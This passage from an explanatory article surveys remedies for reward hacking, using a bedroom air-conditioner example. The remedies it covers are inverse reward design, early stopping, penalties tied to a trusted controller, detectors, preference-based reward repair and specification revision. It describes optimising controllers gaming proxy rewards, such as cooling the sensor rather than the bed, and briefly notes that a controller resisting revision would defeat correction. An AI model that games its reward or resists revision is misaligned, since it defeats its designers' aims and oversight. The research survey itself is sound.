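Another remedy changes how the machine uses its reward. In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, introduced, a program treats the written reward as a clue to what its designer wanted. The program assumes that the designer tested the reward in certain situations and picked one that worked well there:

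P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × V)

V is the true reward earned by the resulting behaviour in those test situations, ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is how good the designer is at writing rewards. The program uses this formula in reverse to work out how likely each possible true reward is, given the reward the designer wrote. It then picks a plan that does well even under the least favourable of the likely true rewards.

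In the bedroom, the engineer tested the controller without the louvre. "Cool the sensor" and "cool the bed" led to the same behaviour in those tests, so both remain likely. Once the louvre is available, the program compares the costs:

| Plan | Cost if the sensor matters | Cost if the bed matters | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool the whole room | €0.72 | €0.72 | €0.72 |
| Aim cold air at the sensor | €0.10 | €0.85 | €0.85 |

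It cools the whole room, even though the written reward depends only on the sensor reading. To do this, it needs some estimate of the temperature at the bed and must allow for the possibility that this temperature matters.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on maps where a simulated robot had to reach a target. The designer had seen only dirt and grass, but 5% of each new map was lava. A robot that followed the written reward literally often drove into the lava, while one that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, which misled the literal robot. The robot using inverse reward design faced a harder inference, because it had to find a reward that fitted behaviour planned from those labels and also estimate that reward's uncertainty.

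This caution applies to anything unfamiliar, so the robot would also avoid a pot of gold that nobody had mentioned. The method needs a lot of planning, and it works only if something close to the true reward is among the candidate rewards. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method so that designers can write a separate reward for each environment, and the program combines them. This is easier than writing one reward that suits every environment.

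### Holding the optimiser back

If too much optimisation causes the damage, engineers can limit how much they optimise. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a rule that stops training before the true reward starts to fall. The rule prevented the fall in every test, but stopping early lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment.

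Engineers can also penalise a controller for behaving differently from a trusted one. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out how large the penalty should be. They assume that the proxy has a known correlation r with the true reward when the trusted controller is running. They then train the new controller against the worst true reward that fits this correlation, which guarantees at least the following improvement over the trusted controller:

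r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(D − g²)

Here g is the gain in the proxy score, in standard deviations, and D grows as the new controller's behaviour departs from the trusted one's. Suppose g is 1 and D is 2. If r is 0.9, the guaranteed gain is 0.9 − 0.44 = 0.46. If r is 0.4, the result is 0.4 − 0.92 = −0.52, so the new controller could be worse than the trusted one.

In five test environments, controllers trained this way did better in the worst case than those from an earlier penalty method, and scored about as well on the true reward. Nobody can measure r without knowing the true reward, so Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

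The guarantee also covers only situations that the trusted controller sometimes gets into. If that controller never moved the louvre, its records contain no evidence of what happens when the louvre moves. The sensible response is for the new controller to leave the louvre alone, but then it also misses any benefit from moving it.

### Watching and revising

People can also let the controller run, watch for trouble and correct the specification. Pan and colleagues tested whether a program could detect trouble by comparing a new controller's actions with those of a trusted one. They measured how often each detector rated a bad controller as more suspicious than an acceptable one, where guessing would score 50%. One detector scored 89% on a traffic task but 45% on the pandemic task. Another scored 88% on the pandemic task but 57% on a different traffic task, so an engineer wouldn't know in advance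 which detector to trust.

Revision works better when people compare actual behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the designer's reward and learn a correction to it. After each round of training, someone compares runs of the new controller with those of a reference controller and says which they prefer. When the designer's reward ranks the runs differently, the program mainly lowers the score of the rejected run. This suits cases like the louvre, where the reward scores a bad plan too highly.

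Training on the repaired rewards produced better controllers than the reference in all four tasks, including traffic, pandemic restrictions and insulin. It also worked at least as well as every alternative the researchers tried, including optimising the original reward while staying close to the reference controller. But the insulin controller's performance eventually got worse when the researchers trained it for longer on its repaired reward. The repair had corrected the errors that earlier controllers exploited, and the longer training probably led the controller to exploit others.

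The preferences in these tests came from the true reward with some random errors, not from people. A person who sees only the temperature log would have no reason to object to the louvre plan.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regularly revising the specification can guarantee steady improvement if three strict conditions hold. The machine must not waste resources, it must change the world slowly compared with how often the person revises the specification, and the person must always choose the attributes that currently matter most. If the first condition fails, the safest choice is to switch the machine off immediately.

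Combining revision with fixed limits can do better. In the bedroom example, the owner could let the controller trade quiet for coolness while everything else stays fixed, which changes their scores from 1 and 7 to 5 each. Then doing the same with fresh air and dry air brings the total to 20, the best possible. The owner has to notice which attribute is scarce each time, and the controller must not resist the revision.

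The broadest test of such remedies had similar results. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) studied 15 environments and cut the frequency of reward hacking by up to 54.6% in controlled conditions. In practice, false alarms and changing conditions made the trade-offs harder.

### When a thermostat is safe

A simple thermostat avoids most of these problems without any of the remedies. It has one action, which cools the sensor and the bed together, and it follows a fixed rule instead of searching for new plans. The harm from anything its rule ignores is also limited. For example, an air conditioner that draws 1.5 kW can use at most 36 kWh a day, which costs €10.80 at €0.30 per kWh. A badly placed sensor can still leave the baby too hot, but a better thermostat won't increase that error.

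Adding the louvre doesn't change this if it just swings from side to side on a timer. The problem arises when a program can choose where to aim the louvre and gets a better score for a lower reading. The same is true of blinds that can shade the sensor, or a fan that can blow on it.

A strong optimiser may be able to exploit a badly placed sensor without new equipment. If the sensor is close to the air outlet, short bursts of cooling could lower its reading before the bed gets any cooler. A thermostat that switches every ten minutes can't exploit this much, but a program that can switch every few seconds might. Pan and colleagues found a similar effect in traffic, where giving the program finer control of acceleration left the proxy score about the same but lowered the true reward. An engineer who replaces an old thermostat with such a program should therefore put a second thermometer by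 the bed, even if the wall sensor has worked well for years.
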